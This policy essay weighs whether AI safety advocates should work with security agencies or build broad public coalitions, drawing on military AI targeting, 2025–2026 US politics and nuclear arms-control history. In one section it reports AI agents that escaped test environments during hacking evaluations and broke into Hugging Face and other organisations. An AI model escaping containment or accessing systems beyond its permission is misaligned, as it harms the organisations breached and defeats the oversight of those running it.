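American use of AI in targeting raises the same worry. In 2024 tests by the 18th Airborne Corps, the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces used Maven with Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of the identifications were correct. On the evidence so far, they attribute the strike on an Iranian school, which killed 156 people, to wider failures such as outdated intelligence. Khlaaf considers AI's role in the strike unclear.

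Records might settle such questions, but a US military spokesperson told Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, that there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI.

The president's June 2026 memorandum is the best evidence that officials have borrowed safety language. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", words that would fit in an alignment paper. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum requires deployment within a month but assigns no office or funding to ensure that the AI has these qualities.

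### What safety advocates can reply

Many safety advocates themselves oppose hasty military use. Hamza Chaudhry, who wrote the War on the Rocks article with Jordan Kane, leads the Future of Life Institute's work on AI and national security. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a human. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* proposes that companies refuse to let governments use bulk data to compile files on people who aren't under investigation.

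Kane and Chaudhry's position still differs considerably from AI Now's. They call the removal of old barriers "necessary" and want faster security approvals for new models, so long as a separate test of performance stays in place. They would compare each model with human analysts. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The comparison would show whether the army is about to make its targeting worse, which it urgently needs to know. But it wouldn't be enough as a safety threshold, because a machine could outperform a tired analyst and still kill more civilians than anyone should accept.

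Advocates can also reply that capability evaluations measure something different. A model that translates Arabic badly might be very good at finding security flaws, and a translation test would miss that. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that combining capability evaluations with systematic safety thinking can be useful. They object to substitution, so this reply works only if advocates also object when an agency uses one test in place of the other.

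The two sides disagree more deeply about whether loss of control belongs in safety engineering. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that AI does only what people build it to do, and that companies describe it as autonomous to avoid blame. She may be right about the blame, but her paper defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways, "including due to the system intent itself". An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers while pursuing its task is unsafe by that definition, whoever is responsible.

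Thresholds are also hard to set for a model with thousands of uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive them from expected harm, accounting for how people might misuse a model and how widely its developer releases it. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, with large uncertainties. For biological weapons, it lacks the key expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. For AI that automates AI research, it bases the threshold on the rate of AI progress, as the companies already do.

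This difficulty is a fair reason for not setting numerical goals for general-purpose models. Reactor regulators worked without such goals for decades by assuming an accident would happen and requiring containment. But the difficulty is a poor excuse in targeting, where the system has a definite task and the Army has already measured how well it performs.

### What accountability groups would ask for

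AI Now's distrust of safety advocates began before the rush toward military AI. In its account of 2023, the AI Now Institute complains that fear of future catastrophe often eclipsed existing harms and drew governments closer to AI companies. The British and American AI safety institutes, for example, worked out testing standards with Anthropic and Scale AI. AI Now also reports that much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill to impose modest safety duties on the largest developers. Safety advocates had backed the bill, so they were not simply serving the industry's interests.

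Given this history, accountability groups would want an alliance with security agencies to begin with a public decision about risk. Khlaaf and Myers West want civil society, legislatures and courts to settle how many deaths are tolerable and whose safety counts, including that of civilians in a war zone. The Pentagon would have to keep its existing standards and test each system for its intended use. Airwars' findings also support a demand for records of when AI contributed to a strike.

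Some groups would refuse the alliance. Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains* reports that more than 200 organisations, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, want governments and companies to immediately stop using AI in targeting.

Short of a ban, the two camps now make several of the same demands, mostly in separate documents but sometimes in joint letters. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called in *Nature* in September 2026 for independent oversight of AI companies, as in aviation and banking. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent test centres, partly outside the Pentagon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for defence AI to meet defined performance standards and stay within its intended use, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West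 want. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) criticised the Pentagon for rejecting Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Khlaaf and safety advocates still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, a claim Khlaaf considers unfalsifiable, but they can campaign to restore the testing office's staff without settling that. An advocate who runs capability evaluations for the Pentagon could also insist that each result come with a list of the uses it does not cover. If the results are classified, though, the advocate may never find out whether an official cited them to approve a targeting system.

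## The case for a broad public coalition instead

Safety advocates who distrust security agencies can turn instead to voters, churches, unions and parents' groups, which can reward or punish politicians but have no power to classify test results. They can also turn to state governments, which can pass their own AI laws. In 2025, a loose alliance of such groups beat the AI industry in Congress.

Alex McCoy, then head of left-wing coalition work at the campaign group Humans First, argued in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that safety advocates need allies whom AI already affects, because they can't match the industry's money. McCoy expects Congress to legislate on AI and expects groups with organised supporters to shape the result. He thinks the people who will fight hardest are those already affected, such as graduates who can't find work or women whose likenesses strangers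 have used in deepfakes. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, similarly thinks advocates must take "side roads", starting with what worries people now and raising extinction later.

Safety advocates' priorities are also closer to the public's than to those of many security officials. An AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that about 8 in 10 adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

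But people can hold an opinion without voting on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The allies would have to motivate people to vote on the issue.

### How the moratorium failed

In 2025 Republican leaders put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's main budget bill. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The House passed the bill before much opposition had formed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, voted for it and said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

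In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf describes how Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI when she found that Congress was about to undo it. The Texas legislature wouldn't meet again for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors wrote that they supported "American AI dominance" but not the loss of their power to protect citizens. Union leaders, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, were on the same side as the governors.

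Opponents of the moratorium on state AI regulation had different reasons, hardly any of which concerned losing control of AI. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfakes, jobs and states' rights among the Republican objections alone.

Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, nearly saved it through a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to halve its length and exempt some state laws. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed overnight. Blackburn then joined three other senators in offering the amendment that removed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The amendment passed 99 to 1.

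That margin overstates the opposition to the clause. Only Thom Tillis voted no, so Cruz must have voted to remove the clause he had fought for. Supporters could see that they had lost and didn't want to be on record backing it. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans, who were enough to defeat the clause because their party had a slim majority and every Democrat opposed it.

The victory was also incomplete. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Rep. Don Beyer's office called it an attempt to kill "responsible safety reforms passed by states" in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025). A coalition that can move senators may have much less influence over a president who doesn't need their votes.

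### New Orleans and the letter to the Senate

The Future of Life Institute tried to make this accidental alliance deliberate. It invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. That account puts the meeting in early January, but the Future of Life Institute, which is the better source because it hosted the meeting, gives the dates as 26–28 January 2026 in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

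The declaration came out on 4 March. It demands human control of AI, the ban on superintelligence that the institute had already called for in 2025, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It also covers family life, addictive chatbots, monopolies and privacy. According to its website, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Bannon signed, and so did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

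Signatories commit to little, because they agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, published its own statement alongside the declaration. In it, the institute called work essential to human dignity and asked for stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. It also rejected the idea that the spread of AI is inevitable, but did not mention superintelligence.

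Conservative opponents of the AI companies don't all want the same thing either. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that building AI was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could embark on. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for caution but said they did "not want to see the AI revolution slowing".

The demands became more exact in September. On the 16th, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, along with five individuals, wrote to the Senate's leaders with three conditions for any federal AI law:

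- The government must set binding, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, instead of leaving this to the companies.
- Independent evaluators must test advanced models, and the tests must be mandatory and transparent.
- Federal rules must be a floor, with states free to add stricter ones.

The signatories included safety organisations such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, consumer and democracy groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. No union or church signed the letter, the most precise statement of what safety advocates want, although those groups had made the 2025 alliance so broad. Perhaps nobody asked them, or perhaps a letter about catastrophic risk and model audits was too far from their own concerns.

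### Did the runaway agents change anyone's mind?

The letter cited a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" that summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. According to DW, the company was testing their hacking skills with limited internet access when an agent reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier OpenAI had described another model that escaped its sealed-off test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

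PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations.

In the advocacy coalition framework (ACF), these were internal events because they happened to companies inside the AI policy subsystem. They might have changed people's policy core beliefs, or just made people pay attention for a while.

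The polls show little change in beliefs. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February 2026. YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in October, after the incidents. Pollsters word their questions differently, so these figures can't rule out a small shift, but they show no sign of a large one.

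A better comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked the same question twice. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Even after a summer of news about escaped agents, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Security practitioners surveyed that year also ranked harmful use by people above agents acting on their own.

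Attention in Congress rose. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) describes senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme that assesses AI systems. They wrote that the rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI systems could do. Representatives from both parties had already introduced a bill in August to monitor AI that improves itself. In arguing for that bill, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) first cites an AI system that had broken out the month before.

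The incidents do not explain all of this. Solender dates several of the new efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned in September about existential risk. Some of the proposals were older ones that suddenly had an audience. Hawley had wanted to regulate AI companies since at least the moratorium fight, so his letter is poor evidence that he changed his mind.

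The people who could block a law hadn't changed their positions. Trump wrote on 14 September that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections.

On 19 November, 26 members of the House founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of them are Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulation. The caucus plans to promote bills from both parties and to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after an incident. A caucus has no formal power, and 26 members are about 6% of the House. Still, unlike opinion polls, it gives advocates named Republicans to work with.

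The founders named loss of control among their worries and gave the July breach as a reason for acting. But in their one-page summary they also warn at length about "threat actors" who use AI to attack infrastructure and banks. An AI agent that breaks into a company looks a lot like a hacker, and the government already has agencies to deal with hackers. The incidents may therefore have strengthened the case for involving the NSA as much as the case for a public campaign. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew another lesson, that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI.

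### Can anyone steer a movement?

Anton Leicht, who warned against handing AI to the security agencies, doesn't want a mass movement either. He argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that movements need simple demands that stay the same, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. Supporters who had marched for a limit on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would by now be defending an obsolete number, and their leaders would look like traitors if they dropped it. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe isn't visible.

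Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards causes that are easier to sell, such as hostility to technology companies in general. He also thinks that organising would undermine existing support. He says the moratorium failed because senators believed the opposition to it was genuine. If they had found that safety charities had paid to create that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign.

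McCoy's own group, Humans First, gathered Trump supporters and left-wing organisers in a New York church hall in March 2026, but a month later it relaunched as a group of conservatives. Amy Kremer, its new leader, told the Washington Examiner for *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Humans First had grown out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, and some Trump allies called it astroturf. Kremer rejected the charge and said the group had become independent before she joined.

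Two of Leicht's predictions, about capture and astroturf, came true here. The joint organisation failed, but in May its conservative half published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Many safety advocates share that demand, but a safety charity could hardly have collected those names.

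This is fairly close to Leicht's recommendation of narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency. His example is Encode, which represents young people and has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Narrow groups can disagree on other questions without arguing about who betrayed the movement. They also give opponents less to attack when someone behaves badly. In April 2026, for example, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack.

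Leicht's other objection is harder to answer. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the response to a draft AI law that two House members, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, published in 2026. The draft would have turned the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law, strengthened their enforcement and funded CAISI, the government's AI testing body. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against Trahan that attacked the loss of state laws without mentioning the safety provisions.

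Leicht describes this as a deliberate bet, reasonable in itself but damaging. The groups had committed themselves to a very broad alliance to defeat the moratorium, and most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on a danger that wasn't their main concern. He accepts that the draft was unlikely to pass anyway, but he worries that politicians who might propose the next compromise will be discouraged by what happened to those who proposed this one.

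Blocking a law is also easier than passing one because it takes fewer wins, and this would be true even for a coalition that agreed on everything. Opponents of the moratorium had to win at only one point, and a few senators were enough. To pass a new law, supporters need the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's support or enough votes to override a veto. The 2025 victory is therefore weak evidence that the same groups could pass a safety law, and by December 2026 they had not passed one.

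Defenders of a broad coalition reply that it lasts. If support for AI safety depends on one agency, a new secretary can end it with a memo, and if it depends on one party, it may end at the next election. Nobody can dismiss governors, unions and churches all at once. The safety groups that rejected Trahan's draft were also betting that public concern would grow and that they would then get a better offer. The record since mid-2025 fits this argument, but it covers only about a year and a half, whereas Zafonte and Sabatier needed 26 years of testimony to show that coalitions in car pollution policy were stable.

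### Agreeing for different reasons

Groups with little in common can write a law together by agreeing on what to do and leaving aside why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea borrowed from constitutional law. Countries with incompatible philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas had in mind researchers worried about present harms from AI and researchers worried about distant ones, but the idea also applies to a pastor and a union organiser.

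They give two conditions for using it. The underlying disagreement must be intractable, at least for now, and the groups must share an urgent practical problem. A coalition on AI easily meets the first condition, since discussion will not settle whether building a superhuman mind is blasphemy. Whether it meets the second depends on how soon one expects dangerous AI, and the partners disagree about that too.

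The agreement also has to be about a specific action. Stix and Maas warn that the parties to a sloppy agreement may settle on principles so vague that nobody knows what follows from them, which hides their disagreement and produces no policy. By that standard the moratorium vote was close to ideal, because everyone could support deleting a clause. The New Orleans declaration is much weaker, because its signatories endorsed a spirit rather than a specific action. The September letter is somewhere in between. Its signatories made a real demand, mandatory independent testing, but didn't say which dangers the tests must cover or what happens to a model that fails.

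Such agreements also break easily, because the partners never find out the limits of what they agree on. Trahan and Obernolte's draft exposed one such limit. Child-safety groups and AI safety groups could both defend state laws as long as nobody offered them anything in return for giving those laws up. Once there was an offer, it mattered a great deal whether a partner valued the laws for themselves or as the best available protection against a catastrophe. Advocates could reduce this problem by asking allies early what they would accept in exchange for giving up some state powers. People presumably put off this conversation because it might end the alliance.

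Another reason Stix and Maas call the device a stopgap is that groups that don't debate their reasons may miss a better policy that the debate would have led them to.

This argument applies to security agencies as much as to the public. An advocate and an NSA official who support the same testing bill also have an incompletely theorized agreement, and Stix and Maas list military uses of AI among the areas where such agreements might work. But secrecy makes an agreement with an agency more fragile. A union has to tell its members when it changes its position, whereas an agency can change how it uses a test without telling its partner that the agreement has broken down.

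### Courting voters and agencies at once

Several organisations already try to do both. The Future of Life Institute hosted the New Orleans meeting, signed the September letter, and supported the survey of security practitioners and workshops on fitting loss of control into official risk analysis. The letter went to two senators, including John Thune, Jason Van Beek's former employer. The Center for AI Safety has promoted a strategy of deterrence to security officials, and Humans First grew out of one of its projects. The center's Action Fund signed the letter, as did Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Rep. George Whitesides's office lists the same three groups as supporters of a bipartisan bill on security threats, along with Google and the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute.

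So it can be done, at least while the demands don't conflict. Few unions or churches object to protecting AI models from theft, but military use is more contentious. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that in March 2026, protesters outside OpenAI's offices chanted against a "robot war" and an "AI surveillance state". The crowd was small, but people who protest for that reason won't stay with an organisation that helps the Pentagon adopt AI faster.

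Test results are likely to force a choice sooner. The September signatories publicly demanded transparent evaluations, but a security agency will often want to classify what it finds. A signatory that accepts secret testing breaks its word to 19 partners. This public commitment can help a group negotiate, because the agency knows the group can't accept secrecy without losing its allies. But it helps only if the agency needs the group's support, and an agency with its own testers may not.

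A public campaign may not keep the agencies out. The letter's signatories asked Congress to empower "the government" to set safety standards but didn't say which part of the government. Congress could choose a civilian body such as CAISI, or it could choose the NSA.

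## What arms control gained and paid for military support

Presidents who want the Senate to approve a nuclear arms treaty first try to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. Many senators take a general's doubts seriously, and few follow the technical details themselves. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's *The Ratification Premium* calls the Chiefs' backing necessary for ratification, though not always sufficient. The Chiefs have usually asked for something in return for it.

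Supporters and critics of working with security agencies both expect military backing to produce treaties, so counting treaties can't show which side is right. If the supporters are right, that backing should have produced limits that mattered, including some on weapons the armed forces wanted, and the concessions made in return should mostly have been programmes the government would have funded anyway. If the critics are right, the limits should have fallen on things the armed forces could do without, and the concessions should have been new weapons that outlasted the treaties.

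### Civilian control, with secrecy attached

In the autumn of 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy and let serving military officers run the atomic energy program. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, endorsed it. Many younger scientists from the bomb project did not, and they went to Washington to brief legislators and reporters. They also founded the group now called the Federation of American Scientists.

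They won their main point, civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, put bombs and reactors under a commission of five civilians. But news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while senators were working on the bill, and Congress added strict conditions. A military committee could appeal against the commission's decisions. Almost all information about making atomic weapons became "restricted data", secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the worst breaches carried the death penalty.

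Civilian control of atomic energy changed less than the scientists had hoped. The armed forces were the Atomic Energy Commission's main customer, and the American stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to more than 1,000 in 1953. AI safety advocates who want a regulator run by civilians should probably worry just as much about whom it would serve.

The scientists' larger aim was international control. Oppenheimer wrote much of a government report of March 1946 that proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country caught doing such work on its own would plainly be breaking the rules. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system worked, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first.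 The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists two American tests that year, both at Bikini Atoll. The armed forces carried them out while the diplomats were still negotiating. By the end of the year the plan had no real chance of being adopted.

This failure is weak evidence about alliances with the military, because the scientists had no bargain with the generals. Truman and Stalin made the decisions, and Stalin was already building his own bomb.

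### An adviser loses his clearance

From 1947 to 1952 Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three months later Truman overruled it.

The government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. After a hearing the following spring, a board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one in June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to run out. The secrecy rules of 1946 had given the commission control over who could read the files an adviser needed, so it could end his advisory role without refuting his views on the hydrogen bomb.

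The board held Oppenheimer's attitude to the hydrogen bomb against him, but it also had his Communist associations from the 1930s and his admitted lies to security officers to consider. Isidor Rabi, another physicist on the committee, had condemned the bomb in even stronger terms, yet he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as chair. So opposing a weapon did not automatically end a career, but it was dangerous for someone whose enemies had other material to use. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, energy secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

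### The four safeguards of 1963

By the early 1960s, people in many countries were protesting radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, both superpowers wanted to ease tensions. Their negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 to discuss a ban on all tests, but could not agree on how to monitor underground explosions. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

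Transcripts published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, show President Kennedy worrying that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would meet, call even this ban a threat, and let the news leak. "God we would be in a terrible shape," he said.

The Chiefs did see military costs. In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they concluded that the United States would be unable to overtake the Soviet Union's probable lead in very large bombs. Meanwhile the Soviets could use underground tests to catch up in small battlefield weapons. They supported the treaty anyway, on four conditions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reproduces and which became known as the safeguards:

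- A "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests.
- Modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
- Facilities ready to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly if necessary.
- Better means of detecting Soviet violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Senators wanted a promise that this would happen. Kennedy gave it in a letter to the Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen. He hoped the letter would "dispel any fears or concerns in the minds of Senators" (Kennedy, 1963, *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*). It helped win over Dirksen, a Republican, who brought others with him. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

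That was 14 votes more than the treaty needed, so Kennedy may have conceded more than he had to, but he couldn't have known that in July. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, was refusing to commit himself, and the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* suggests he might vote no because he was angry about a contract for a fighter aircraft.

What happened to testing? The table uses the Department of Energy's counts and leaves out 28 tests held jointly with Britain.

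| Years | US tests | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1957 | 117 | 9 |
| 1958–1962 | 183 | 37 |
| 1963 | 43 | 43 |
| 1964–1968 | 229 | 46 |
| 1969–1992 | 454 | 19 |

The United States carried out 300 tests up to the end of 1962 and 683 from 1964 onwards. These totals exaggerate the increase after the treaty, because the second period is much longer and both superpowers had suspended testing for nearly three years from late 1958. The five-year averages, which are a fairer comparison, were about a quarter higher after the treaty than before it, although no later year matched the 96 tests of 1962.

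The treaty's real gain was that all the later tests were underground. Historians at the National Security Archive, a research institute unconnected with the NSA, call the treaty a significant public health success because it ended the superpowers' tests in the atmosphere. But they also write that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. In 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, said the tests since 1963 had made the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible. He said the missiles would have been "at best" a fraction as effective without those tests.

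In 1963 the Chiefs believed they were accepting a lasting disadvantage in large bombs, and they didn't yet know how much they could learn from underground tests. They therefore agreed to a limit on something they wanted for themselves, which is the hardest prediction for supporters of an alliance to confirm. The case also fits the advocacy coalition framework, because the Chiefs gave way on where to test but kept their policy core belief that the country needed better nuclear weapons.

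### Why doves pay more

Kreps and colleagues explain such bargains with a mathematical model. Each politician in it cares about two things: the resources left over for other purposes, and the country's share of some international prize, which depends on how its military spending compares with its rival's. A politician's satisfaction is

U = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the share of national resources that the country spends on its armed forces, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician values the prize. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one.

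Suppose the rival spends 10%. A politician with a *g* of 0.4 will want to match that, a hawk with 0.9 will want to spend 20%, and a dove with 0.225 will want to spend only 5%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the paper's formula. The dove would cut spending to 5% even if the rival cut nothing, so senators learn nothing about whether the rival can be trusted to keep a treaty when a dovish president signs it, but they learn a good deal when a hawk does.

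A dovish president therefore needs a senator to endorse the treaty who knows the secret facts and is hawkish enough for colleagues to believe. The senator can demand something in return, usually military spending that the treaty doesn't limit. Kreps and colleagues call this concession a "ratification premium".

In the model, a hawk's endorsement of a treaty carries information even when the president has won it with concessions. A hawk would demand much more to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one, so other senators can judge the danger from the size of the concessions, but only if they can see them. In the nuclear cases they could, since most of the concessions were public promises about budgets. If a security agency received a classified AI programme in return for its support, its endorsement would be a much less useful signal to legislators.

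The main evidence comes from two pairs of treaties.

| Agreement | President | Main payments | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Trident submarine, B-1 bomber | Approved, 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Defence budget growth of around 4% | Withdrawn in 1980 |
| SORT, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Very little | Approved unanimously |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation | Approved, 71–26 |

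Nixon didn't mind making his concessions. His adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway, and Nixon had asked for extra Trident money before the talks ended. Carter had cancelled the B-1, and he had to bargain with Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator who wanted the defence budget to grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation. Carter resisted for months before announcing an increase of around 4% on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty.

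This comparison rests on only four cases, and the two Democrats also faced harder circumstances. Carter had to deal with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Obama with a more partisan Senate and a Russia that had invaded Georgia two years earlier. Kreps and colleagues accept that partisanship and real hawkishness look the same from outside. Still, safety advocates are in a similar position to dovish presidents. Legislators know that advocates would want to slow down AI whatever China did, so advocates can expect to have to concede more than hawks would to win legislators' support.

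In the SALT I talks, concessions to the military went beyond spending. The United States had begun to put several warheads on each missile, and the administration did not seek a ban on this, partly because the Chiefs would not support one.

### A test ban paid for and rejected

The most important limit on American nuclear testing began without the support of the Joint Chiefs. In 1992 Congress added a nine-month halt to nuclear tests to a spending bill. The first President Bush disliked the halt but signed the bill, which also funded a huge particle accelerator in his home state of Texas. President Clinton extended the halt, and the last test on the government's list took place in September 1992. The end of the Cold War made the halt much easier to achieve, and Moscow had stopped testing a year before Bush signed the bill.

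Clinton then tried to make the halt permanent through the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. He promised six safeguards to keep the support of the laboratories and the generals. One was a large programme to check ageing warheads with experiments and computer simulations instead of nuclear tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress spent $68.9 billion on this work between the financial years 1996 and 2008.

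The Joint Chiefs kept their side of the bargain, and their chairman, General Henry Shelton, told senators that they supported the treaty "with the safeguards package". The laboratory directors were less helpful, because they would not guarantee that the new programme could permanently replace testing. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority but received 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Bower (2008) notes that people considered the rejection the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

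Senators who opposed the treaty accepted the safeguards offered in exchange for military support. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards," and the Senate added them to the treaty resolution without objection before voting the resolution down. Funding for the weapons programme continued after the vote and was $8.8 billion a year by the financial year 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016).

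Clinton did not get the treaty, but the United States did not resume testing after the vote. The programme gave each later administration a reason not to, because the energy and defence secretaries could report every year that the warheads still worked. The money arguably bought a halt in testing, though no law guarantees it and any president can end it.

The Chiefs did support the treaty, but they did not persuade enough Republicans, only 7% of whom voted for it. This is uncomfortable for advocates because an agency can give its own endorsement but does not control how legislators vote.

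### New START and what followed it

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It replaced a less demanding treaty that had passed without trouble, and Obama's staff expected this one to pass easily too.

The Obama administration spent months courting Jon Kyl, a Republican senator and longtime opponent of arms control whom his party trusted to negotiate. Obama promised $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads. After Republicans did well in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion. Kyl then refused to support the treaty. Obama kept the offer open and won the support of Bob Corker of Tennessee instead, and the Senate approved the treaty on 22 December.

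The limits were more modest than they sounded. New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts the earlier treaty had cut deeper. New START also didn't require either country to destroy any warheads. Its main practical gain was that American and Russian officers could visit each other's missile bases and count the weapons there. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Obama's bargain produced about nine years of inspections and fifteen years of limits.

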